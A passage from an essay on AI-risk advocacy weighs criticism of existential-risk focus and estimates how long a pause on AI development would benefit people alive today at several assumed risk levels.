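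Karpf argues in *Against Jackpot-Longtermism* that concentrating on existential risks gives people an excuse to ignore inequality, racism, sexism and even climate change. Talking about people alive today doesn't answer this criticism by itself, because a campaign about everyone's death can neglect those problems just as easily. The November suit is a slightly better answer because it includes harms that AI has already done. Coefficient Giving's much larger budget for global health is some evidence that the criticism doesn't apply to it.

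### Whether the living would want a long pause

A pause of several decades is the policy most likely to expose a gap between public and private reasons. "You and everyone you know might die" is a strong reason to wait for a safer launch, but without a medical breakthrough, everyone you know will die anyway. So whether people alive today would gain from a long pause depends mainly on how high the risk is.

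Assuming Bostrom's 1,400-year lives and a death rate that rises with age, even a pause that removed all the risk would leave people alive today worse off than an immediate launch if it lasted more than about 12 years at a launch risk of 10%, 41 years at 50%, or 70 years at 90%. Yudkowsky and Soares think a launch would almost certainly kill everyone, so they can argue for a very long ban solely for the sake of people alive today. Irving's 50% estimate supports a pause of years, and perhaps of a few decades if safety work is slow but successful. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and wants a thirty-year pause needs a reason beyond the interests of people alive today.

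That reason doesn't have to be longtermism, since people alive today also want humanity to continue. An advocate could ask them how many of their own expected years they would give up for that. Their answers might justify a longer pause, but the message tests and polls haven't included this question.
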